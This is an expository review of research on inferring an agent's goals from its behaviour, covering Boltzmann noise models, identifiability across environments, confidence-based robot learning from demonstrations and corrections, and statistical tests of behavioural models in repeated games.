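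Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give a simple example in which one person chooses between two options, worth 1 and 2. Suppose the better option has no error, and the error on the worse option is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. 90% of the time, the worse option appears to be worth 3, so the person chooses it. Because the rare −18 brings the average error to zero, a preference for the worse option looks like unbiased noise.

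Haile and colleagues conclude that the choices in a single game contain no information about the payoffs if those payoffs are unknown, as they are for an observer inferring a goal. To learn about the payoffs, the observer must first make assumptions that restrict the errors. The Boltzmann model restricts them tightly. With three actions, behaviour has two free probabilities but the model has one free parameter, so it can fit only points along a curve. Goeree and colleagues, replying to an earlier draft by Haile and colleagues, propose weaker restrictions, the most important being that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. In a matching-pennies game where one winning outcome pays 9 instead of 1, their conditions allow only 16.7% of all possible combinations of choice probabilities.

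This restriction leads to the wrong answer for the woman who misses her turning. In fog she takes the worse road more often than the better one, so an observer that rules this out must conclude that the road to the library is the better one for her in those conditions. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic experimental evidence that people choose worse options more often than better ones, but they show that it could happen without strange errors. If errors in judging one option's payoff vary much more than errors on the others, people may choose that option more often than a better one whose payoff they judge accurately.

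Another way to test the model is to watch the same people in several games and assume that the distribution of errors stays the same. Haile and colleagues show that, under this assumption, if a change in the game raises the expected payoff of one action and leaves the other payoffs unchanged, people must choose that action at least as often as before. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) develops a test that doesn't require a particular formula for the errors. But the distribution may change between games. According to Haile and colleagues, most studies fit a new noise parameter for each version of an experiment, and one study of auctions tested for a fixed distribution and rejected it.

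### One wrong turn with several causes

An observer with the right assumption about random errors can still misjudge the agent's circumstances. Steinhardt and Evans note that the observer may be wrong about the agent's available actions, information, or long-term plans. Suppose the woman usually turns left to the café, but turns right one clear morning.

Roadworks may have closed the left-hand road, leaving her no choice. An observer that thinks she could have gone left will infer that she wanted to avoid that road. She may have read that the café was shut, which would change her beliefs but not her preferences. Or she may have gone to borrow a book for an exam in June. If the observer stops watching in May, it will never see what the book was for. She may also have been thinking about something else.

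The observer gives this right turn the same low probability in all four cases, as with the cook's plate, although only the case with the book involves a goal that could be missing from the list.

The same confusion occurs when the odd behaviour happens regularly. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, a person keeps forgetting their passwords and has to reset them. An observer that doesn't allow for forgetting infers that they like resetting passwords. In another, someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. They may believe it works, have picked up the wrong bottle, or want its side effects.

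These explanations differ in what the person would do if something changed. If the woman went right because of the roadworks, she will go left when they end. If she went right because she had read that the café was shut, she will go left when she hears that it is open.

### What several environments can identify

Even an observer with a correct behavioural model needs such changes to separate how much an agent likes an action from how much it likes what follows. Suppose the left-hand road runs through a park and ends at the café, and nothing the woman cares about lies to the right. She turns left on 90% of clear mornings. With β = 1 and no discounting, the park and the café are together worth ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to her, but the observer can't tell how much each contributes.

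Now the café moves to the end of the right-hand road, and she turns left on only 25% of mornings. The park's value minus the café's must therefore be ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10. The two equations give 0.55 for the park and 1.65 for the café.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an observer sees how an agent behaves in two environments, or with two discount factors, and the two cases differ enough in how actions affect the future. Then either one reward function fits both, up to an added constant, or none does. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward function.

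The theorem allows every reward function that depends on the listed situations and actions, so if none fits the behaviour, another assumption must be mistaken. The description of the situations may omit something the agent cares about, or the behavioural model may be wrong.

But a wrong behavioural model can also produce a perfect fit. Suppose nobody has told the woman that the café has moved, and she keeps turning left on 90% of mornings. An observer that assumes she knows will solve the same two equations, get 2.20 for the park and 0 for the café, and conclude that she only wanted a walk. Steinhardt and Evans describe the same mistake about a person who walks to a café that has already closed.

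A third environment can expose this mistake. If the city fences off the park and diverts the left-hand road around it, the observer expects her to choose at random. She still thinks the café is on the left, so she turns left on about 84% of mornings. No values for the park and the café now fit all three sets of choices. The observer learns that something is wrong but can't tell what. She might have missed the news or be turning by habit, or the left-hand road might have some other attraction that isn't on the list.

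The theorem by Cao and colleagues is consistent with the one by Armstrong and Mindermann, who say that watching an agent in more environments may not solve their problem. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the planner, including the amount of noise, and that the planner is the same in both environments. Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, including one that reproduces by habit whatever the woman does in each environment.

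### Predicting what an agent will do somewhere new

An observer may only want to rule out certain actions in a new environment, which could be easier than identifying a goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out when this is possible for an observer with considerable advantages. The observer can measure the quantity that the agent maximises. It assumes that the agent makes no errors and that, in the familiar environment, the agent has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions. The observer doesn't know what the agent believes would happen elsewhere.

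In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. About 40% of patients have blood pressure in a certain range, and among them B works for everyone and A for half. A new drug now puts all patients in this range. An observer can't be sure that the system will choose B, because nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to the treatments once they are in the range. The system may believe that B would work for 80% of all patients and A for 20%, or that A would work for 80% and B for 40%, and both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen.

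To rule out treatment A, the observer has to show that B is better even in the worst case, where B fails for every patient it hasn't seen in the range and A works for all of them. The smallest possible advantage of B is

0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

where 0.4 and 0.2 are the shares of all patients who are in the range and recover with B and with A, and 0.6 is the share outside it. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can rule out A if and only if this number is above zero. With the same recovery rates, that would require more than two thirds of patients to have been in the range already.

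Watching the agent in more environments can narrow its possible beliefs. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, it can't rule out any decision. An agent that overlooks small differences is also harder to predict, because a decision's worst-case advantage must exceed the smallest difference the agent reliably notices. Some beliefs can never be learned this way, such as whether the agent thinks a patient would have fared equally well as a member of another group, one common test of fairness.

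Bellot and colleagues also consider a missing goal, in which the system maximises its own notion of health rather than the one the observer measures. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two relate, it cannot use the system's behaviour to rule out anything the system might do in the new environment. Suppose instead the observer assumes that, when its own measure indicates health, the system's notion agrees at least 90% of the time. The smallest possible advantage of B is then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64.

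Bellot and colleagues take this as a sign that behaviour could still be informative. But assuming that the two measures always agree about healthy patients is never enough to rule out a decision, because the result of that formula still can't rise above zero. The system might also regard many sick patients as healthy, so the observer needs a second assumption, for example that the system does so at most 10% of the time. With that assumption, if 90% of patients were already in the range, B's advantage would be at least about 0.2, and the observer could rule out treatment A without knowing the system's exact goal.

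## Can a fitted noise level reveal that the goal is missing?

An observer can't prove that its list of goals is complete, but Bobu and colleagues tested whether a robot can use situational confidence, the fitted β, to detect that something is missing. This works best when the missing goal is mostly unrelated to the features the robot knows. It fails when a known feature also explains the behaviour, and it can falsely indicate a missing goal when someone with a known goal acts in a way the behavioural model doesn't predict.

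### A walker who steps around a spill

The idea began with robots that had to predict where people would walk. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) considered a small drone that flies through a room while a woman crosses it. The drone assumes that she wants to reach a certain spot by the shortest route, and uses the Boltzmann formula to give each step a probability. Steps that start longer routes have lower values. With distances in metres, a step that adds 20 centimetres to her route is about one-seventh as probable as a step straight towards the spot if β = 10, but 99% as probable if β = 0.05.

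Suppose a woman walks around spilled coffee that is missing from a drone's model of the room. With β fixed at 10, the drone keeps predicting that she will head straight for her destination, and it may come dangerously close to her. Fisac and colleagues let the drone track the probabilities of about ten values of β and update them after every step. Her detour makes the low values more probable, so the drone's prediction spreads over more of the room and it gives her more space. If she has several possible destinations, the drone tracks a probability for each combination of destination and β. Fisac and colleagues called β "model confidence" because a low value may reflect a poor model instead of an erratic person.

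Between steps, the drone also moves its belief about β slightly back towards equal probabilities, so recent steps count for more than old ones. This lets it regain confidence once she has passed the spill, but it also stops the drone from building up evidence, over many walks, that a destination is missing from its list.

To test the method, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared a drone that inferred β with one that fixed it at 10 and one that fixed it at 0.05. When the drone knew everything relevant, all three versions kept similar distances from the walkers. When there was a spill, the drone that inferred β generally stayed farther from the walkers than the other two and still reached its own target sooner. Only the third setting had a missing goal: people walked to two known destinations and then to an unknown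 one. Inferring β saved several seconds in that setting but didn't improve safety, measured by the smallest distance between drone and walker.

The drone's β falls in the same way whether the cause is a spill or an unknown destination. This hardly matters for avoiding collisions, since giving the person more space is sensible in both cases, but it matters more when a robot is trying to learn what the person wants.

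### Scoring every goal at every noise level

Bobu and colleagues applied the idea to a robot arm that learns how to carry a cup. A person guides the arm through a whole movement, and the robot infers how much she cares about three features: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. As in the earlier formula for paths, the probability of a movement is proportional to exp(−β × θ · Φ), where θ is the vector of weights on the features, Φ is the vector of feature totals over the movement, and θ · Φ is the movement's cost. To calculate the probability, the robot has to compare the movement with the alternatives.

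Each weight can be 0, 0.5 or 1. After scaling every vector to length one and removing duplicates, Bobu and colleagues had 19 weight vectors. They combined these with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, which gave 171 combinations, all equally probable at the start. It is impossible to sum over every possible movement, so they used a sample of 1,500. A planning program had optimised each one for a random weighting of the three features. They say that this sampling method has no theoretical justification but works well in practice.

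After a demonstration, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each of the 171 combinations. It finds the most probable β for each weight vector. If all 19 of these values are below a threshold ε, it takes this as a sign that the person's goal is missing. It can then stop and ask her what she meant, or disregard the demonstration.

For a given weight vector, the best β is the value at which the model's average cost equals the cost of the person's demonstration. Suppose that half of the sampled movements cost 1 under those weights and half cost 3. A demonstration that costs 1.2 gives a best β of 1.10, and one that costs 1.8 gives 0.20. A demonstration that costs 2 or more is no better than the average alternative, so the best β is zero, or the lowest value on the grid.

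The lowest β on the grid lets the robot treat the demonstration as nearly random, an explanation that an observer with a fixed β lacks. If this β explains the demonstration best, the robot ends up with no strong preference for any goal.

The fitted β depends on which alternative movements the demonstration is compared with. The 1,500 sampled movements are all good ones by some weighting of the known features, so a demonstration has to be quite good to beat their average. If the sample also included erratic movements, almost any sensible movement would look good by comparison, and β would rise even if the person's goal were missing.

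### Twelve people and one cup

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint robot arm from a high shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table while it held a cup. The robot always considered the same three features, but what people tried to demonstrate varied.

| What people tried to do | Known to the robot? | Result from one demonstration | Result from all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β for the right goal in 10 of 12 cases | Right goal, with a lower β |
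| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β for every goal | Low β for every goal, more firmly |
| The same, from another starting position | No, but related to a known feature | High β for the laptop goal in some cases, low β for every goal in others | Low β, with the laptop goal slightly ahead |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes, but hard to demonstrate | Several goals favoured, no clear winner | Right goal, with a fairly high β |

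The first two cases went as the researchers had hoped. But even in the first, two people carelessly brought the cup too close to the laptop. That was enough to lower the best β, the number that is supposed to reveal a missing goal, from 100 for a single good demonstration to about 1 for all 12 together. The robot still chose the right goal.

The second and third cases differed only in the starting position. People had the same wish, and the robot had the same list. From the new position, some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person's body also kept it well clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the people who took them were protecting the laptop. As with the two paths across a room, whether the robot inferred noise or a wrong goal depended on how the missing goal correlated with a listed one.

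Other people in the third case ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their body. The robot estimated a low β for them, and their demonstrations lowered the estimate when it considered all 12 together. If everyone had moved like the first group, extra demonstrations would only have made the robot more certain about the laptop.

In the fourth case, by contrast, the robot had the right feature on its list, but a single demonstration looked noisy because the robot's model of how people would act on that feature was wrong. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from it at every moment. By that measure, the best movement lowers the cup immediately and then keeps it just above the table. Most people lowered it gradually, which seemed more natural.

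These examples show that β often moves in the right direction. But Bobu and colleagues present the resulting beliefs case by case and give no rates of missed goals or false alarms, so we can't tell from them how reliable a threshold on β would be.

### Comparing a push with the smallest one that would do

People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it works. The robot then has to respond during the movement, which leaves too little time to score every combination of goal and β. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) estimates β without first knowing the person's goal.

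Suppose a robot arm carries a cup too close to a woman, and she pushes it away, which also lowers the cup a little. The robot's model has only one feature, the cup's distance to the table, and nothing for its distance to her body. If the robot treats every push as a deliberate correction to that feature, it will infer that she wants the cup lower. But a small push straight down would have lowered the cup just as much, so if that was her goal, she wasted most of her effort.

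The method assumes that a person first decides what the known features should be, and then looks for an easy push that achieves this. Let u be her push and ‖u‖² its squared size, which stands for effort. Among all the pushes with the same effect on the known features, the goal-related part of the cost is the same, so it cancels out. That leaves

P(u) ∝ exp(−β × λ‖u‖²)

where λ says how much people dislike effort. The robot then finds u*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features in the same way. To avoid summing over all the alternatives, the method approximates them with a bell curve centred on u*. The logarithm of the probability becomes

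ln P(u) ≈ −βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) ln β + constant

where k is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary. The first term makes a high β costly if the person wasted effort. The second favours a high β because it makes sharper predictions. The sum is largest when a small increase in β changes both terms by the same amount in opposite directions:

λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) = k / (2β)

Solving for β gives the estimate

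β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Suppose pushes have two dimensions and λ is 1. The woman pushes with a force of 3 downwards and 4 sideways, so her squared effort is 25. If sideways force doesn't affect the cup's height, a downward push of 3 would have been enough, with a squared effort of 9. The difference is 16, so β̂ is 2/32, or about 0.06. If she had pushed 3 downwards and only 0.5 sideways, the difference would have been 0.25 and β̂ would have been 4. For a push straight down, the difference is 0 and β̂ has no upper limit.

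A low β̂ therefore means that the person could have changed the known features with much less effort, which suggests that she wanted something else. But β̂ also depends on how hard she pushes. If she doubles the force of her first push without changing its direction, the wasted effort quadruples and β̂ falls to about 0.016. So someone who pushes hard can seem to have a stranger goal than someone who pushes gently at the same angle.

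### Learning less from a push that does not fit

The robot still has to decide what to do with a β̂ of 0.06. Bobu and colleagues told people which feature to correct, so they knew whether the features on the robot's list could explain each push. They calculated β̂ for explainable and unexplainable pushes and fitted a separate distribution to each group. Bayes' rule then converts the β̂ of a new push into the probability that the push is explainable. For example, if a β̂ of 0.06 is four times as common among unexplainable pushes as among explainable ones, and both kinds are equally likely beforehand, the probability is 20%.

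The robot then updates its weights by

new θ = old θ − α × p × (Φ after the push − Φ before it)

α sets the step size, and p is the probability that the push is explainable, given β̂ and the change the push made to the features. In earlier methods p is always 1, so the robot takes the full step after every push. If p is 0.2, it takes a fifth of the full step, and if p is 0, the weights don't change. When a push lowers the cup, the distance to the table shrinks, so the bracket is negative and the robot puts more weight on staying close to the table.

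People often change several features by accident, so the robot estimates a separate β̂ for each feature it knows. An accidental change to one feature then doesn't stop it from learning about another.

To test whether they could use β̂ to distinguish the two kinds of push, the researchers asked 12 people to adjust one thing about the arm's movement: its distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. The robot recorded the pushes without learning from them. The researchers then calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot's model had included only some of these features, so the same push could be explainable in one calculation and unexplainable in another.

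Explainable pushes had a significantly higher β̂ (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The p-value means that a difference this large would be rare if β̂ were unrelated to explainability, but it doesn't measure how well β̂ would sort individual pushes. The test statistic implies that explainability accounts for only about 2% of the variation in β̂, although this may understate β̂'s usefulness, because a few very efficient pushes can have enormous values that dominate the variation. Unexplainable pushes had values close to zero, while explainable ones varied widely. A high β̂ therefore seems to indicate that a push concerns a known feature more reliably than a low β̂ indicates that it doesn't.

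The unexplainable pushes also changed the known features noticeably. A robot that learned from all of these pushes would have picked up preferences nobody was trying to teach it.

### What happened when the robot used β̂

Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people correct the robot as it learned. They worked with two versions of the robot, one that estimated β and one that kept it fixed. With each version, they corrected some features that were on the robot's list and some that weren't. In some tasks the arm carried the cup too high above the table, and in others it held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers first showed each participant the desired movement, so everyone was trying to teach the same thing.

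Their main measure was regret, the difference between the features of the robot's actual movement and those of the ideal one. When the relevant feature was missing, regret was significantly lower for the robot that estimated β (p = 0.001). When the robot knew the feature, regret did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). The study therefore found no sign that estimating β did harm, but with only 12 people it can't rule out a small loss.

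The researchers also measured how far the robot's estimated weights travelled during learning. The path is long if the robot keeps learning something wrong and the person keeps pushing it back. Estimating β made the path significantly shorter when a feature was missing (p = 0.0025), but the difference wasn't significant when the feature was known (p = 0.1584).

In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning from the robot that estimated β (p = 0.0046). Their ratings of how well the two versions completed the task (p = 0.348) and understood what they wanted (p = 0.46) did not differ significantly. The last two results are expected, since a robot that disregards pushes about the cup's angle still doesn't take the angle into account.

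The 2018 and 2020 papers report the same results for the recorded pushes and the user study, so the later paper isn't a replication. Ten of the user study's 12 participants had a technical background. The researchers calibrated and tested the method on the same robot arm with the same kinds of correction, so it is unclear how well it would work on a different robot or with an unfamiliar missing feature.

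### Why more candidates can hide the problem

Bobu and colleagues consider the biggest limitation to be that a robot can mistake a missing goal for slight noise. This becomes more likely as the list of candidates grows. The warning appears only when every candidate fits badly, and each extra candidate might fit by coincidence, so an observer that allows every possible reward function will never get a warning.

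A longer list of candidate goals is more likely to include the true one, but if the true goal is still missing, β is less likely to show it. More varied demonstrations can help, as they did in the rearranged room. In the third case with the robot arm, the people who ignored the laptop provided evidence that the others could not.

Someone also has to decide how low β must be before the robot raises a warning. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting this threshold with a few simulated demonstrations for each task, since only relative values of β are meaningful. For pushes, the method needs recorded examples of both explainable and unexplainable ones. The value of λ then makes little difference, as long as it stays the same during and after calibration. Another setting is the expected spread of feature values after an unexplainable push. If it is far too high or far too low, p approaches 1 and the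 robot learns from every push again. Bobu and colleagues had no automatic way to choose it.

Calibration is also difficult. To collect examples of unexplainable pushes, designers have to think of a feature, leave it off the robot's list, and ask people to correct the robot. The features that cause trouble in practice will be ones the designers didn't think of, and pushes about those may look different from the examples collected.

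Finally, Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong behavioural model. The people who lowered the cup gradually and Alice, who put off her paper until the last day, all had goals that were on the list, but their behaviour could still make the fitted β fall. The distinction matters because a robot that lacks a feature needs to learn it, whereas if the behavioural model is wrong, adding features may only teach the robot to treat people's habits and mistakes as things they want.

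### A robot that hands back control

A later test used β to decide how much a robot should help. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, had people steer a simulated seven-joint arm with a keyboard while the robot added movements of its own towards the goal it had inferred. The robot estimated a separate β for each known goal:

β̂ = t × k / (2 × (excess cost + constant))

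where t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of dimensions of movement. To get the excess cost, the robot adds the cost of the path so far to the lowest possible cost of finishing, and subtracts the cost of the best complete route. If a person has travelled 6 units and has 8 left, but the direct route was 10, the excess is 4. The factor t allows for the fact that even a good operator makes more small errors over a longer path.

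The person's share of control is 1/β̂, up to a maximum of 1. At a β̂ of 4, the robot takes three quarters of the control, and at 1 or below, the person has full control. If β̂ is below a threshold for every known goal, the robot takes this as a sign that the person is doing something new and can ask for demonstrations.

In one experiment, Zurek and colleagues tracked an ideal path to a destination that wasn't on the robot's list. The robot's belief in one of the known destinations quickly rose to 1, while β̂ stayed low for all of them. If the robot had used its belief to decide how much to help, it would have taken full control and steered towards the wrong place. As in the cup example with a fixed β, the robot became certain of the best of several bad explanations. The fitted β avoids this because it measures how well each goal explains the path separately from the others.

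Eleven people then tried the system, and compared it with no help and with a standard form of assistance that grew stronger as the arm approached the predicted goal. When the robot's candidate goals included theirs, the new system did about as well as the standard one and better than no help. When they wanted to reach an unknown destination or pour from a cup, they needed less effort with the new system than with standard assistance (p = 0.0005) and stayed closer to the intended path (p = 0.005). They did about as well with no help, because the robot had mostly not intervened. They still rated the new system poorly on these tasks until it had learned the new goals.

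This supports using β to decide when to stop helping, at least in a simulation with a few distinct goals. The evidence isn't fully independent, since Bobu and Anca Dragan worked on both this study and the earlier ones. Zurek and colleagues also warn that a very clumsy operator with a known goal could look like someone with a new goal.

### Work since 2025

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the 12-person study of corrections, and no test that reports how often a low β correctly indicates a missing goal. Recent work has extended pedestrian prediction or approached the same problem in other ways.

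Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, kept the joint belief about destinations and β but ran the calculations on a graphics processor, which allowed about 125 predictions a second for one person. Their robot moved among up to five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, using five values of β and up to 21 possible destinations.

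With several people in the room, the predictions covered most of the free floor and the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues then made the robot assume that anyone standing still would not suddenly move fast. They also observed near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and the people. They didn't report a test with a destination missing from the list, so the near-misses don't show whether β failed to fall when it should have.

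Many goal-inference methods can't use a fall in β as a sign that the true goal is missing. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods still require designers to choose β in advance. In its gridworld experiments, setting β slightly too low worked better than setting it too high. A low setting may help with ordinary errors, but a fixed β can't fall when the observer sees behaviour it can't explain.

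Another approach makes the person's input less ambiguous. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a single push changes many features at once. It proposes that the person move an object while the robot's movement stays the same, so that the object is the only possible explanation for the correction. If someone moves the laptop and leaves everything else alone, the robot has no reason to think they were concerned about the table.

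*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) replaces the single β with a separate one for each feature. The method measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If people reliably keep the arm away from an obstacle, the arm's distance from it will be similar each time. If the distance varies widely, people may not care about the obstacle, or they may care but not have thought to show it. The robot compares these explanations and asks about features that people probably care about but didn't demonstrate clearly.

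This method can find a neglected feature but not a missing one, because the robot can only measure the spread of features it already has. Correlated features could also mislead the robot. If everyone who protects their own body also happens to pass the laptop at about the same distance, the robot will see a tight cluster of distances and may conclude that they were being careful with the laptop.

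## Do the unexplained actions form a pattern?

A fitted β measures how much of an agent's behaviour the candidate goals leave unexplained, but not when the unexplained actions happen. If those actions serve a missing goal, they will vary with whatever the agent values under that goal, whereas random errors should be unrelated to anything outside the observer's model.

### Ten defections in 200 rounds

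Suppose an observer plays 200 rounds of a game with a partner. In each round, each player can either cooperate or defect, gaining at the other's expense. The observer believes that its partner wants to cooperate but defects by mistake in 5% of rounds, so it expects about 10 defections, and it sees exactly 10.

But 20 of the rounds had much higher stakes than the rest, and all 10 defections happened in those rounds. If the partner errs at random, any set of 10 rounds is as likely as any other to contain the errors. There are C(200,10) such sets, or about 2.2 × 10^16, and only C(20,10) of them, or 184,756, lie entirely within the high-stakes rounds. The probability is therefore

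C(20,10) / C(200,10) ≈ 8 × 10^−12

or about 8 in a trillion. The error rate is just what the observer expected, but the timing refutes the idea that these were random errors.

Statisticians run this kind of check on residuals, the differences between what happened and what the model predicted. Here the residual is 1 − 0.05 for a round with a defection and 0 − 0.05 for a round without one. The residuals add up to +9 over the 20 high-stakes rounds and −9 over the other 180. They cancel out, which is why the error rate looked right. If the errors were random, the total for the high-stakes rounds would have a standard deviation of about 1, so 9 is far outside the normal range.

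A Boltzmann model can predict different error rates in different rounds, because errors become rarer the worse they are for the agent. If a cooperative partner especially wants to avoid defecting in high-stakes rounds, the observer should expect even fewer than one defection in those 20 rounds. The model could have explained the defections as errors if they had happened mostly when little was at stake.

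An observer can also compare two explanations directly. A partner that defects in half of the high-stakes rounds and never otherwise is about 170 billion times more likely to produce this sequence than one that errs in 5% of all rounds. But the observer can only make this comparison once its candidates include the explanation based on stakes. To check the residuals for a pattern, it needs a record of the stakes but no theory about why they matter.

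The same check would have helped the observer that fitted a β of 0 to the agent carrying a cup. If it had also recorded where the person was sitting, it could have noticed that the agent took the path farther from the person on all 100 trips.

### When every candidate is wrong

An observer that only compares its candidates with each other won't notice this kind of problem. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2016) studied observers that choose among "types". A type is a complete description of how another agent behaves, including the probability of each action after any sequence of events. They point out that an observer's beliefs rank the types against each other and are "no measure of truth".

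In one example, a partner alternates between left and right, starting with left. The observer considers two types of partner. One always plays right, and the other repeats the sequence left, right, right. Each type correctly predicts only about half of the partner's moves. If the observer only has to match its partner's move once, it will still succeed by the second round, because both types correctly predict that the partner will play right in that round.

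Now suppose the observer considers only one type, which alternates but starts with right. This type predicts the wrong move every time, so the observer, expecting to match its partner, keeps playing the opposite move and never finishes the task. If the type allows for even a little noise, Bayes' rule keeps its probability at 100% because it is the only candidate, and the observer treats every move its partner makes as an error.

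Albrecht and colleagues call a list of types "critical" if it can trap the observer in this way. They prove that if the list isn't critical and the observer only chooses actions that really could lead to success, the observer has some chance of finishing any task it could finish if it knew the true type. But checking these conditions requires knowing the true type, so an observer without that knowledge needs a test it can run while it watches.

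### Testing a model without a rival

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) develops such a test. It illustrates the difficulty with a model whose predictions change every round and an agent with three possible actions. The last column below is the probability the model assigned to the agent's actual action, divided by the probability it assigned to the most likely action.

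| Round | Predicted probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Action taken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

The model gave every observed action a nonzero probability, so the observer can't rule the model out completely. But the average score is only 0.47. If the model were correct, the expected average would be about 0.81, and an average of 0.47 or lower would occur only about 3 times in 1,000.

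With five rounds, one can work this out by listing every possible sequence. For longer interactions, the algorithm of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy uses simulation. In every round, it draws an imaginary action from the model, given everything that has really happened so far. These imaginary actions form a comparison sequence. The algorithm then calculates

T = average over τ of [score of the first τ real actions − score of the first τ imaginary actions]

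where τ runs from the first round to the current one. To find out which values of T are normal, it draws more imaginary sequences, usually 50, and puts each of them in the place of the real one. This shows how T would be distributed if the model were correct.

In the long run, the random variation in T follows a bell curve, but early on the distribution can be lopsided. The algorithm therefore fits a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, and keeps updating it as the interaction continues. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy approximate the p-value by dividing the curve's height at the observed T by its height at the peak, and the algorithm rejects the model if this ratio is below 0.01. On an ordinary bell curve, the ratio falls below 0.01 about three standard deviations from the peak, where the usual p-value would be about 0.002, so rejecting a model takes stronger evidence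 than the 0.01 threshold suggests.

The score in the table is one of three they tried. Another compares the probability of the action taken with the probabilities of actions the model would typically produce. The third compares how often each action occurred overall with how often the model predicted it.

They first tested the algorithm on simulated agents that acted at random, with probabilities that changed every round. They ran 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds each and gave the observer the correct model in half of them. With most combinations of scores, the algorithm made the right decision in close to 100% of rounds, whether the agents had 2, 10 or 20 actions. It did very badly at rejecting wrong models when it used only the overall frequencies of actions, because over time the agents used every action about equally often, so the frequencies matched even when the individual predictions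 were wrong.

The results were worse for agents that responded to the other player's moves in 78 simple two-player games. The algorithm generally accepted correct models but often failed to reject wrong ones. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute these failures to the algorithm only watching. Until someone defects twice in a row, for example, a partner that retaliates after two consecutive defections looks just like one that never retaliates. Accuracy improved considerably when the other player moved at random, because this brought out more of the agent's behaviour. Accuracy remained fairly low for agents controlled by neural networks, partly because some of these networks behaved almost identically.

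An observer can also test its whole list of candidates at once. Albrecht and colleagues show how to combine the candidates into a single model by averaging their predictions, weighting each candidate's by how probable the observer considers that candidate. If the test rejects the combined model, the true goal may be missing from the list, but the behavioural model could be wrong instead, as it could when β is low.

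The three scores would also fail to detect the pattern in the 200-round game if the high-stakes rounds were scattered through it. With a constant error rate of 5%, each score depends on how often the partner defects, and 10 defections in 200 rounds is exactly the expected number. Users can write their own scores, and one that counted defections in high-stakes rounds would reveal the pattern, but a user would have to suspect that the stakes matter before writing it.

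### Accident or intention

In *Accident or Intention*, Au and Nau (2006) looked for a different kind of pattern by checking whether the odd behaviour continues. They studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In the noisy version, each move has a small chance of turning into its opposite, and neither player can tell whether the other's move was intended.

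Tit for tat is a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. If both players use it, one accidental defection caused by noise can start a long feud. Au and Nau's longer account, *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (2006), explains why the players may disagree about who started it. A player whose move went wrong still thinks they cooperated, so the other player's retaliation looks unprovoked.

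Au and Nau wrote a program that learns how its partner responds in four situations, defined by what each player did in the previous round. It starts with tit for tat as its model of the partner. When the partner has responded the same way several times in a row in one of these situations, the program treats that response as a firm rule of the partner's behavior.

Suppose the rule is that the partner cooperates after both players have cooperated, and the partner then defects. The program starts counting violations but keeps acting as if the rule were true. If the partner follows the rule the next time the situation recurs, the count returns to zero, so the program has in effect treated the defection as an accident. If the count exceeds a threshold, the program treats the change in behaviour as real and starts to learn new rules. It keeps the old ones as defaults until they fail too often or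 a new rule contradicts them.

Au and Nau's most successful version used a threshold of 4. A much lower threshold would have caused many false alarms, because accidents often come close together. They calculate that a 200-round game with 10% noise has an 84% chance of noise in two consecutive rounds at some point, a 16% chance for three, and a 1.8% chance for four.

Au and Nau took the idea of judging an incident by past behaviour from a British officer's story about the First World War. During a lull, British and German soldiers were standing in the open when shells landed nearby. A German soldier apologised and blamed the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau think the apology was convincing because the German infantry had already shown that they wanted to keep the peace.

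Nine versions of the program competed in a 2005 tournament with 165 programs, 200-round games and 10% noise. Seven of them finished in the top ten. The best came third with an average of 408 points, behind two programs that each had 19 others designed to feed it points. Tit for tat came 33rd with 388, and a variant that retaliates only after two consecutive defections came 30th.

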